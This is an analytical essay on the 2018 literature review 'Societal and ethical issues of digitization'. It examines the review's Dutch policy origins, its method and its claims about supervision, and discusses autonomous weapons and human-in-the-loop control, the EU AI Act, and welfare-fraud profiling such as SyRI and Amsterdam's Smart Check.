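# "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" by Lambèr Royakkers, Jelte Timmer, Linda Kool and Rinie van Est (2018)

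## What the article is, how it was made and how often it is cited

"Societal and ethical issues of digitization" is a literature review published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2018. Lambèr Royakkers, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote it with Jelte Timmer, Linda Kool and Rinie van Est, who all had ties to the Rathenau Instituut. The institute, the Dutch body for technology assessment, studies the social and ethical effects of new technology so that parliament and the public can form a judgement.

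The authors use "digitization" to mean the spread of digital technology into homes, bodies, behaviour and social life, not just the conversion of paper or film into computer files. They take six technologies, gather the moral problems that other scholars have raised about each, and sort those problems under six "public values", goods that they think society must protect. They found little supervision (laws, regulators and courts that protect a value in practice) outside privacy and data protection.

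### From a Senate motion to a journal article

On 23 September 2014 the Dutch Senate debated privacy and the oversight of the intelligence services. Ten months earlier the newspaper NRC had reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that a Dutch intelligence service had hacked internet forums. During the debate, Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a broader motion about the growing network of internet-connected devices, which senators from five other parties also signed. They expected the technology to connect everything and everyone, and called that development unstoppable. They wanted the government to have the Rathenau Instituut examine whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitization.

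The Ministry of the Interior passed the request on in September 2015, and the institute published its answer, *Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), in February 2017. The report is almost two hundred pages long and has the same four authors as the article. They took the request for a committee as a sign of a deeper worry that Dutch law and institutions could not cope with what was coming. To see what ethics committees had achieved, they reviewed half a century of Dutch experience with computing, biotechnology, research on human subjects and animal experiments. They then mapped which Dutch organisations were dealing with which digital problems, up to October 2016.

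They advised against relying on a committee. It could not by its nature repair the gaps they had found, they argued, and ministries and companies might park the hard questions with it and wait. They added that their own study had already done much of a committee's groundwork. That is fair as far as the list of problems goes, though it is also what one would expect the body that compiled the list to think. (The institute did acknowledge that it belonged to the system it was judging.) Instead they proposed a programme of five actions:

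- a working group across ministries, to form a government view of digitization;
- stronger supervisory bodies;
- a "Digitization Agreement" in which companies, government and civil society would write down their duties, on the model of the Dutch Energy Agreement;
- a national debate;
- regular debates in both chambers of parliament.

The article includes none of this programme and closes with a general call on government, industry, civil society and the public to act. Most of the article comes from the report's third chapter, often sentence for sentence, but in a different order. The report has a section for each technology, with the values as sub-headings, whereas the article has a section for each value and discusses the technologies within it. The article's reference list does not include the report. Someone who reads the article first can easily miss both the political question behind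 it and the accompanying research on Dutch institutions.

### Six technologies and six values

The authors distinguish three "worlds" that digital technology has entered and choose two technologies for each. For the material world of streets, factories and homes, they choose the Internet of Things (everyday devices with sensors and an internet connection) and robotics (machines that sense their surroundings and act on them). For the biological world of bodies and behaviour, they choose biometrics, which identifies people by traits such as a face or a fingerprint, and persuasive technology, which is designed to change what people do. Their example of persuasive technology is a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. For the socio-cultural world, they choose virtual and augmented reality, which replace a person's surroundings with computer-generated ones or lay digital information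 over them, and digital platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, which connect people who offer something with people who want it.

The six values are privacy, autonomy, security, balance of power, human dignity and justice. The authors barely define them, so the reader has to work out what each covers from the cases under it.

Privacy gets the fullest discussion. One example is a Samsung television with a camera for face recognition, a microphone for speech recognition and a 46-page privacy policy. Samsung recorded when and how people used the set, and warned them in the manual that anything sensitive they said nearby could be sent to a third party. The owner has consented to this by accepting the terms, but people who must give permission to one device after another stop reading. The authors ask whether the duty to protect a household's privacy should then lie with the owner or the manufacturer.

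In their discussion of security, Royakkers and his coauthors argue that a computer break-in can now injure someone. At a conference in 2011, the New Zealand hacker Barnaby Jack showed that he could take complete control of a friend's insulin pump and could even make it give a fatal dose. Many makers of household devices had never had to consider such attacks because their products had not been online before.

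The article illustrates the issue of balance of power with Amazon's deletion of certain George Orwell e-books from its customers' reading devices during a copyright dispute. The authors explain that Amazon could do this because customers had the books on loan and had not bought them. They see the same shift in power wherever a product depends on the maker's software or becomes a service for a monthly fee. The buyer has the object at home, but the company keeps control of it.

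The authors sort problems only loosely under the six values. Unemployment, for example, comes under human dignity, and whether an employer may use wearable devices to steer how staff behave comes under balance of power, although the authors' worry there is about the employee's autonomy. Even in the 2017 report, the exploitation of platform workers is an issue of balance of power in the summary table but of justice in the text. The values therefore work better as a checklist than as a classification, and the number of problems under each means little. The authors tie the values to human rights law to show that they reflect more than personal preference. Privacy and justice correspond to the rights to private life, equal treatment and a fair trial, and dignity and safety appear in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Neither document names autonomy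 or equal power relations, but the authors argue that both follow from rights that the documents do name.

### What the authors left out

The 2017 report has a fourth world, the "digital" one, with two more technologies: artificial intelligence, and big data together with the algorithms that process it. The article has no such section, but it uses much of the text elsewhere. The passages on news filters are in the section on autonomy, those on biased job advertisements are under justice, and those on the Chinese citizen score are under balance of power. The conclusion includes most of the remaining material on big data, including a few lines on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The article omits the report's account of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs sold so many shares that the market lost billions within moments and then recovered most of it.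 It also omits a proposed standard for making algorithms transparent, the warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI, and the report's section on a seventh value, control over technology.

The article surveys digital ethics but treats AI only as a part of other technologies, never as a subject of its own. A reader in 2026 will probably find this its oddest feature. The authors knew AI was important, since a year earlier they had written that many of the other technologies they discussed depended on progress in AI and big data.

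The article also omits the report's central idea, a feedback loop described by Kool and colleagues. Devices measure something in the physical world, software analyses the measurements, and the result immediately changes something in the physical world, which the devices then measure again. A smart thermostat does this with a house's temperature and its occupants' habits. Kool and colleagues believed that such loops marked a new phase of digitization, and they linked the values to the loop's stages. Collecting data raises questions of privacy. Analysing it raises questions of justice, because software categorises people by methods they cannot inspect. Applying the results affects autonomy and dignity, because the system then starts to steer people or do their work.

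The article drops the loop, except for a remark about devices that send data to the cloud and take instructions from it. It therefore lacks an explanation for its main finding, that supervision is well developed for collecting data but limited for analysing and applying it. Kool and colleagues observed that the debate about digitization had centred on large-scale data collection since the 1970s, and privacy law is largely a response to that. If they are right, one would expect this imbalance in supervision. Royakkers and van Est restored the loop in a 2020 paper on autonomy.

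### How the authors searched

The authors describe their method in one paragraph. For each technology, they searched for its name or a synonym together with one of six words: ethics, ethical, moral, morality, normative or normativity. They used search engines such as Google Scholar and Scirus, and the Dutch library database PiCarta. They looked mainly at literature from 2010 onwards and described the issues they considered most urgent and problematic. They then searched newspapers and news sites for stories to illustrate some of these issues.

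The article doesn't give the number of publications reviewed or the rules for including them. According to the 2017 report, the authors started with about 100 publications per technology and, in a first screening, kept the 20 to 40 they considered most relevant. Google Scholar returns many thousands of results for searches like "robotics" and "ethics", so the authors must have filtered the results to reach about 100, and nobody else could apply "most relevant" as a rule. Six technologies with 20 to 40 publications each would make 120 to 240 publications, if none were counted twice. The article's reference list has 88 entries, ten of them from newspapers, magazines or broadcasters.

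The article is therefore a narrative review. Its readers rely on the authors' judgement of what matters, whereas a systematic review uses a search that others can repeat. This is a reasonable way to map problems, and the authors say openly that their map is incomplete. But the method limits what one can conclude. A search for ethical vocabulary mostly turns up objections, and in a footnote to the 2017 report the authors accept that they concentrated on possible harms and left the benefits aside. The review also cannot show how common a harm is. The examples of the television, the insulin pump and the Orwell deletions all come from journalism, in the *Guardian*, *Wired* and the *New York Times* respectively. Each is good evidence that something happened or could happen, but no evidence of how often.

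Nobody could have used Scirus, Elsevier's free search engine for scientific literature, for a study that began in September 2015, because it closed in early 2014. Elsevier told its library partners that it would retire the service, probably by 31 January 2014, in a message reproduced in consortium.lu's *Scirus is set to retire in early 2014*. Kyoto University Library's *Scirus(サイラス)サービス終了のお知らせ* (2014) also gives the end of January as the date. The Senate passed its motion almost eight months later, and the ministry made its request a year after that.

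So the authors either did some of the searching years earlier, for another project, or reused a description of method from older work. The robotics part is the most likely candidate. *A Literature Review on New Robotics* (Royakkers and van Est, 2015) had already reviewed the ethics of robots in the home, health care, traffic, the police and the army, based on a Rathenau study from 2011 and 2012, when Scirus was still running. The references fit this guess but don't prove it. Five of the article's sources on robots date from 2010, including the main ones on whether a machine may decide to kill. The search cannot all be old, since more than half of the 88 references date from 2014 or later, and Scirus can have supplied almost none of those. The discussion of robots, however, probably reflects the debate of about 2010 to 2015.

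### The claim about supervision

The article's main claim is stronger in the conclusion than in the abstract. According to the abstract, supervision has developed furthest for privacy and data protection, and is "not as well organized" for "discrimination, autonomy, human dignity and unequal balance of power". In the conclusion, supervision of those same issues is "hardly organized".

The abstract and the conclusion make different claims. The abstract makes a comparison, which would hold even in a country with decent protection against discrimination, as long as its protection of privacy was better. The conclusion comes close to claiming that no such protection exists, so a single active regulator or a working body of equality law would be evidence against it. The comparison leaves out security, although the 2017 report grouped it with privacy among the better protected values.

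The literature search cannot support either version, because searching for "ethics" and "biometrics" turns up moral problems, not what regulators are doing about them. The evidence comes from the survey of Dutch institutions and the conversations with experts in the 2017 report, which the authors left out of the article. They therefore present a finding about the Netherlands in 2016 as a statement about digitization in general. The article itself gives little support for it. The authors note that the EU's new data protection regulation offers only partial protection against profiling, which means sorting people into categories by analysing data about them and treating them accordingly. They mention that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had set up an ethics advisory group, which they take as a sign that the issues had reached the agenda without becoming policy.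 They also assert that supervisory bodies and citizens know too little about what is coming.

The report also supports the milder wording. In it, Kool and colleagues urged all regulators to work out what they could do about discrimination, dignity and power within their existing mandates, and expected that existing rules and powers would sometimes be enough. That advice would make little sense if supervision hardly existed. It fits a situation in which regulators existed but had not yet turned to digital cases, which is roughly what "not as well organized" means.

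The situation was also changing while the article was in press. In *Directed digitalisation*, a follow-up covering January 2017 to June 2018, Kool, Dujso and van Est (2018) found that Dutch governance had improved and that the country had moved on to carrying out policy on privacy and security. Understanding of algorithms, the protection of democracy and a fair data economy had reached the political agenda but had not yet become policy, while facial recognition and virtual reality were not on the agenda.

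### Citations

In April 2026 Crossref counted 225 citations of the article and OpenAlex counted 301. Crossref is the registry where most academic publishers record their articles. It counts a citation only if the publisher of the citing work has registered that work and supplied a reference list with an entry that matches the article. OpenAlex, a free index of research, combines Crossref's records with material from university repositories and elsewhere, including theses and preprints, so it finds more citations but sometimes counts two versions of the same work. In both totals, a work that mentions the article in passing counts the same as one that argues with it.

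OpenAlex also calculates a field-weighted score, which divides a work's citations by the average for works of the same type, year and field. This article scores about 60, or about sixty times the average. It has 301 citations, so comparable works average about five or fewer. Most academic writing is cited very little, so a few hundred citations are enough for a very high score.

The yearly counts in OpenAlex show when the interest came.

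| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 56 | 51 | 63 | 46 | 28 | 12 |

More than half of the article's citations date from 2021 to 2023. By 2025 the annual count had dropped to less than half its peak, though it may still rise because indexes add recent publications with a delay. The article received 12 citations in the first months of 2026, a faster pace than in 2025.

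## Armed robots and control over technology

Royakkers and colleagues name seven recurring themes in their introduction, including control of technology, which they count among the blind spots because civil society groups and policymakers had paid it little attention. Yet the abstract lists six themes without it, and no section has it as a heading. Control reappears in the conclusion, among the values they tie to human rights law, and the summary table lists "control and transparency of algorithms" under balance of power. They don't explain these differences. Perhaps they cut the theme late and left some mentions of it in.

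### What the 2017 report said about control

The 2017 report treated control as a full theme that included the transparency of algorithms, responsibility, accountability and unpredictability. Kool and colleagues illustrated it with systems that had gone wrong without being attacked. A computer scientist's smart home in Berlin suddenly stopped responding to commands, and the lights, heating and kitchen appliances would not switch on or off. A burned-out smart lamp had sent so many replacement requests that it brought down the whole network. During a hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014, Uber's software registered a surge in demand from people trying to get away and raised fares to four times the normal rate. Uber apologised and said that surge pricing "kicks in automatically". The Flash Crash was the largest of these cases. The lamp, the pricing software and the trading programs all worked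 more or less as their designers had intended, but in circumstances the designers had not foreseen.

The report's main remedy was transparency. It described a proposed standard under which a company would disclose who is responsible for an algorithm, what data it uses, how it weighs them, how often it makes mistakes and when it is in use. Kool and colleagues thought this would be difficult to achieve because companies treat such details as trade secrets and even the developers of a self-learning system cannot predict how it will react to every situation. They mentioned Musk's and Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI as a longer-term version of the same worry, but only in two sentences and without examining the argument.

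The article omits all of these examples. It keeps the passage on machines that decide for people and puts it under autonomy. The report did the same, although its summary counted autonomous weapons under control. Autonomy concerns whether a person still gets to choose, while control concerns whether anyone can predict, explain and stop what a machine does, and who is responsible for it afterwards. When a military robot kills someone by mistake, the main problem is control, even though the victim has also lost all autonomy.

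### In, on and out of the loop

The article describes a shift in robotics "from in-the-loop to on-the-loop to out-of-the-loop", a phrase it takes from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey was criticising the US military's plan to move in stages towards robots that kill automatically, which most of its roadmaps had included since 2004. The article presents the same sequence as a general trend that also appears in household devices, and explains it by the growing amount of information, which machines can process far better than people. This may explain driver support or medical diagnosis well, but it leaves out that governments were choosing this course for weapons and could choose otherwise.

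Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farmhouse, and its software classifies the truck as a rocket launcher. With a human in the loop, the software shows the truck to an operator and attacks only if ordered to. With a human on the loop, the software selects the truck and starts the attack, while the operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the software selects and attacks the truck, and the operator may learn about it only afterwards. These are the usual definitions, as in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012).

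Royakkers et al. define the middle term, "on the loop", to mean that the person "makes a decision based on information in the system". In the example, the software would report a rocket launcher and the operator would decide whether to fire. By the usual definition, that operator is still in the loop.

The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, because of distraction, doubt or a lack of time. The drone then destroys the truck under the usual definition but not under the article's. A reader who relies on the article will therefore think that the step from in-the-loop to on-the-loop is small and that the real danger starts with full automation. By the usual definition, that first step is already large, because the drone now attacks unless the operator intervenes. Human Rights Watch went further and classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because the supervision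 was too limited to make a practical difference.

Still, the article's version covers a case that the usual one misses, in which a person has the formal power to decide but knows nothing about the target except the information the machine provides.

### Arkin's case for ethical robots

The only defender of armed robots cited in the article is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. He argues that robots will surpass humans in moral decisions because they make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who are under tremendous stress.

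Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons, and freedom from emotions such as fear and anger is only the third. The others are:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may eventually have better sensors than a soldier.
- It need not ignore information that contradicts what it expects, as people under stress do. Arkin thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.
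- It can combine information from more sources, and faster.
- It could watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations.

Most of his evidence concerns people. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports the point about emotion.

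The article is right about the general direction of Arkin's argument, but it presents a research programme as a forecast. Arkin writes that he is "convinced" robots can behave more ethically than soldiers, but he also calls his first steps very preliminary, says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed, and lists the problems that remain. These include teaching robots to tell combatants from civilians and making clear who is responsible when a machine kills. The article raises responsibility as an objection to Arkin without mentioning that he lists it himself.

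The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but not that robots would do better, since Arkin had no comparable data on robots. His first reason, that a robot need not protect itself, is no argument for taking the human out of the loop, because a remotely controlled robot need not protect itself either and its operator is in no danger. Much the same applies to better sensors. Only his reasons about emotion, bias and speed specifically favour letting the machine decide.

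Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, makes the more technical objection that Arkin's software would need other systems to interpret a scene before it could apply the laws of war, and those systems did not exist. By itself, the software could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Sharkey points to the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at it if it isn't friendly. The Harpy cannot determine whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

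Sharkey expected even limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, to take up to fifty years, but image recognition has improved much faster than that. Better image recognition does less to solve two other problems he raised. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which is hard to turn into code. Software can help choose the bomb that kills the fewest bystanders, but someone must first judge whether the military gain justifies killing any, and that judgment depends on the aims of the whole campaign.

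### Who answers for a robot's mistakes

"Societal and ethical issues of digitization" argues against Arkin that nobody can hold a robot accountable, and that many scholars therefore think robots should never make life-and-death decisions. The support for "many scholars" is a footnote about a 2010 workshop of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, where most participants signed a statement that a human must always make such decisions. The workshop was titled "Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems", so its participants probably did not represent the full range of opinion. The 2017 report also cited a 2015 open letter from more than a thousand experts, which is better evidence but does not appear in the article.

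The objection that a robot cannot be held accountable also applies to a missile, and in that case courts deal with the people who built and fired it. Defenders of armed robots can argue that courts could likewise deal with commanders and manufacturers. Sharkey replies that with an autonomous robot it would be hard to decide which of them to blame. The commander sent it on its mission, but the fault may lie with the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the officials who decided to deploy it, and any of them could claim that someone had tampered with the machine. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, think this matters less than critics suppose. They argue that trials after the fact are only one way to make armies obey the law, and that insisting on individual criminal guilt could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey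 answers that without accountability nobody would enforce compliance, and more civilians could die.

Both sides have a point, but about different cases. A commander who uses a robot known to confuse farmers with fighters is reckless, and a court could find so without a new legal theory. The case is harder when a robot passed its tests and then did something nobody expected. The commander could not foresee it, the programmer did not choose the target and the manufacturer met the specification. Each had some of the knowledge and some of the control, but perhaps none had enough of both to be guilty. The Berlin lamp raised the same problem, though without deaths, and the article could have discussed it better if control had remained one of its themes.

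A further question is whether the gap justifies a ban. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for regarding such weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still finds it strong enough to support a ban.

### Should a self-driving car make its own moral choice?

The article then applies the same question to traffic. A driver with half a second to choose between hitting a truck and hitting a child on the pavement acts on instinct, but a computer has time to compare the options. The authors ask whether society should leave the moral decision to the car or determine beforehand what it must do.

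Deciding beforehand what a car should do in a crash and "leaving it to the car" are not really alternatives. A car's software acts on rules that engineers wrote, or on behaviour it learned from data and goals that engineers selected, so leaving it to the car also settles the matter beforehand, but without specifying how. There is a difference of degree, because people can inspect a written rule, while the developers of a learned system may not know what it will do in a particular crash. But whether anyone can check the car's behaviour is again an issue of control.

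The example also overstates what the car can do. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about seven metres in half a second, and full braking for that time slows it by only about 14 kilometres an hour. The car can calculate a response in that time but can barely carry it out, and it can only estimate how each manoeuvre would affect the people involved. In practice, braking earlier will save more lives than better rules for choosing whom to hit.

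The article omits a more useful question that Kool and colleagues had asked, which is whether the consumer, the government, the designer or the manufacturer should decide. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving partly answers it. The car must put human life above everything else, and if it cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, so in the article's example it could not take the child's age into account.

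### Whether supervision followed

For civilian AI, the main change is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and places most of its duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The Act covers much of what needed control according to the 2017 report, and regulation is now far more developed than the phrase "hardly organized" suggests.

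However, the Act's oversight requirement (Article 14) doesn't directly cover either of the paper's main examples. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Cars remain under the EU's separate vehicle approval rules, which are to take the requirement into account later.

The AI Act has also been slow to take effect. Its bans began to apply in February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due in August 2026, more than eight years after the paper appeared. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

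States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ran into the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to the AFP story in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the 128 parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate". Most states want a binding treaty, 98 of them according to a mid-conference headline from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But every decision requires consensus, and the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant to accept limits on its use.

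The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its disappointment seems justified, because the states have committed to two years of drafting and the result need not be binding. The article's stronger wording about supervision therefore still holds fairly well for armed robots.

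### What a human in the loop secures

Even a treaty requiring a human in the loop might achieve less than its supporters hope. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

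As far as anyone has reported, Maven was not an out-of-the-loop weapon. It reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before, but it suggests that there can be little time for a second look. If the file on the Minab building was out of date, an officer could have approved the strike in good faith, whether or not the officer used AI. Requiring a human in the loop guarantees that somebody gives permission. To catch an error, that person also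 needs time, a source of information other than the system, and enough authority to refuse.

A human in the loop should at least make it easier to establish who was responsible. By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

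## Welfare-fraud profiling and justice

Welfare offices also use software to pick people out of large amounts of data, but to investigate them rather than attack them. The article treats such profiling as a question of justice, yet it mentions its best Dutch example, the fraud-detection system SyRI, only in the conclusion and only as a threat to privacy.

### Three problems of justice

Royakkers and colleagues first discuss the presumption of innocence in relation to biometrics. A biometric system can class someone as a terrorist, a criminal or unreliable, and that person must then prove the system wrong. The label may stay in a database without the person knowing. They later apply the same reasoning to fraud. Investigators used to collect data about people they already suspected, but profiling lets them collect the data first and find suspects in it.

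They then turn to exploitation and exclusion by platforms. Uber drivers work very long days and have little say when the company changes its fares. A driver whose rating falls below 4.6 stars, when the average is 4.8, can lose access to the app and the income from it. The authors remark that Uber drivers have to be cheerful to make a living, unlike ordinary taxi drivers, who are free to be grumpy. Their summary table, like the one in the 2017 report, lists exploitation under balance of power instead.

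The last problem Royakkers et al. raise is discrimination by automated systems. Profiling becomes unjust when it repeatedly disadvantages the same group, and leaving race or religion out of the data doesn't prevent this, because other variables correlate with them. A profile can also be self-fulfilling. Someone with a poor credit score gets a loan on stricter terms, which makes them more likely to fall behind on payments and end up with a worse score.

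### How SyRI flagged people

From 2014, the law allowed Dutch agencies and municipalities to combine their files through SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system for risk indication) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The article mentions data on fines, debts, benefits, education and integration. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the full list had 17 categories, which also covered work, taxes, property, housing, pensions, permits and health insurance, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

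A project began when two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run one. A foundation that handles data for municipalities merged their files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the coded records through a risk model. The model added points for each "risk indicator" that applied to a person, and anyone whose total reached a preset threshold became a potential hit. The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report for those cases. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person about the report, so they could find out only by asking.

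The government kept the indicators secret but gave parliament a few examples. One was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Another was a bank balance that grows exponentially within a year. Rarer indicators earned more points. Many honest people have unusual lives, so this rule is questionable unless the rare circumstance is also more common among fraudsters.

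SyRI grew out of earlier experiments. In a project that began in 2005, officials compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their registered living situation. Between 2008 and 2014, joint inspection teams carried out 160 projects. They used SyRI or its precursors in 22, most of which targeted particular neighbourhoods. Five more SyRI projects followed under the new law, including in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The State confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

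The claimants in the court case objected that inspectors who look harder in poor neighbourhoods will find more irregularities there, which confirms those neighbourhoods' reputation. Kool and colleagues had described the same effect in policing, where extra officers in an area record more offences, so the software predicts more crime there. "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" could have applied this argument to SyRI, but it omits the argument altogether.

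### What a flag is worth

The presumption of innocence matters even when a profiling system works well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them commit fraud. The system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. About 85% of the 585 people it flags are innocent.

A welfare office would still have good reason to want this system, because checking 585 claimants at random would find about six fraudsters instead of 90. But honest claimants so outnumber fraudsters that even with an error rate of 1%, the system would flag more innocent people (99) than guilty ones (90).

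How unjust this is depends on what officials do after someone is flagged. If they make one phone call and close the file, 495 innocent people lose a few minutes. If they stop payments until those people prove their entitlement, they shift the burden of proof, which normally falls on the accuser. SyRI lay between these cases, because officials could not impose a penalty based on a risk report alone, but the court found that a report significantly affected a person's private life.

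The overall error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of the 9,900 honest claimants have a migrant background, and the system wrongly flags 8% of them but only 2% of the others. It then flags 396 innocent people in one group and 99 in the other. The total is still 495 and the error rate 5%, so an office that checked only the overall figures would miss the difference between the groups. The State did not show the court how the inspectorate had validated SyRI's model, so the actual error rates could have been better or worse than these.

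### The judgment of February 2020

A coalition of civil society groups, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the State over the SyRI legislation. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for certain purposes, including the country's economic wellbeing, but the interference must have a basis in law, be necessary in a democratic society and be proportionate to its aim.

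The judges agreed that benefit fraud undermines support for social security, that the State should use new technology against it, and that there was a pressing need to act. They ruled against the legislation because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's privacy. It gave no information about how the risk model worked or which facts could count against someone, so people could not defend themselves against a report or check that officials had used their data properly. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary, and there was no independent review before a project started to check that it needed all the data.

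The State argued that SyRI only compared existing facts with a simple decision tree and did not learn or predict anything. The judges could not verify this because the State had withheld the model, saying that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. That worry is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why an independent expert could not have examined the model in confidence.

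The court found a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example on the basis of low income or an immigration background, and held that nobody could tell whether the safeguards removed this risk. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, though many accounts of the case suggest it went further. The inspectorate's analysts checked each hit for errors, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was also secret. The court held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate in itself.

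The court did not decide whether a risk report was the kind of automated decision that EU data protection law prohibits, or whether the legislation was clear enough for people to foresee its effects. It also did not consider Article 6 of the Convention, which contains the presumption of innocence, so it did not address the main concern about profiling in the paper. The court refused to order the State to publish the risk models or destroy the data, and it left in place agencies' general power to exchange data to combat fraud.

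Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief against SyRI and called the outcome a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. The claimants won, and the government did not appeal. But the court objected to SyRI's particular rules and their secrecy, so a more open system with independent checks might pass the same test.

The article's description of SyRI as a privacy problem turned out to be legally accurate, since the claimants won on privacy grounds, but it is incomplete. The judges wanted transparency partly because of the danger of discrimination, so well-developed privacy law also helped protect people from discrimination, an area where, according to the article, there was hardly any supervision.

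### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, involved a different system from SyRI. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and an algorithm played a leading role, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The tax authority ran that algorithm to select benefit applications for closer inspection, whereas SyRI belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs and combined the files of many agencies.

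The scandal is stronger evidence of harm than the SyRI case, because the SyRI court ruled on legislation and did not establish that any particular person had been harmed. In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly because its risk model had used applicants' nationality, which the regulator called discriminatory. Supervision of discrimination therefore existed, again through data protection law, but it came far too late for the families.

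### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021 Amsterdam set out to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud and still treat people fairly. Its system, Smart Check, assessed new applications for social assistance. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the data included applicants' addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms describes a model, trained on past cases, that used 15 data points to label applications as "research-worthy" or not. An employee then checked the label.

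The first version of Smart Check gave biased results in testing, so Amsterdam revised it and ran it on live applications from April to July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and that the city found the system was still not "fair and effective" and scrapped it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on its results through a public records request.

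The trouble probably comes partly from the training data. Records of past investigations reflect whom officials chose to investigate as well as who broke the rules, and a correction that works on old cases may not work on new applicants. Differences in fraud rates between groups also make it hard to treat them equally. In the invented example, 1% of claimants committed fraud and 85% of the flagged people were innocent. Suppose 2% of a second group of 10,000 commit fraud, and the system makes errors at the same rates. It now catches 180 fraudsters and wrongly flags 490 people, so only 73% of those flagged are innocent. Honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is stronger evidence of fraud in the second group. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise both the error rates and the share of flagged people who are innocent, so somebody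 has to decide which kind of fairness to prioritise.

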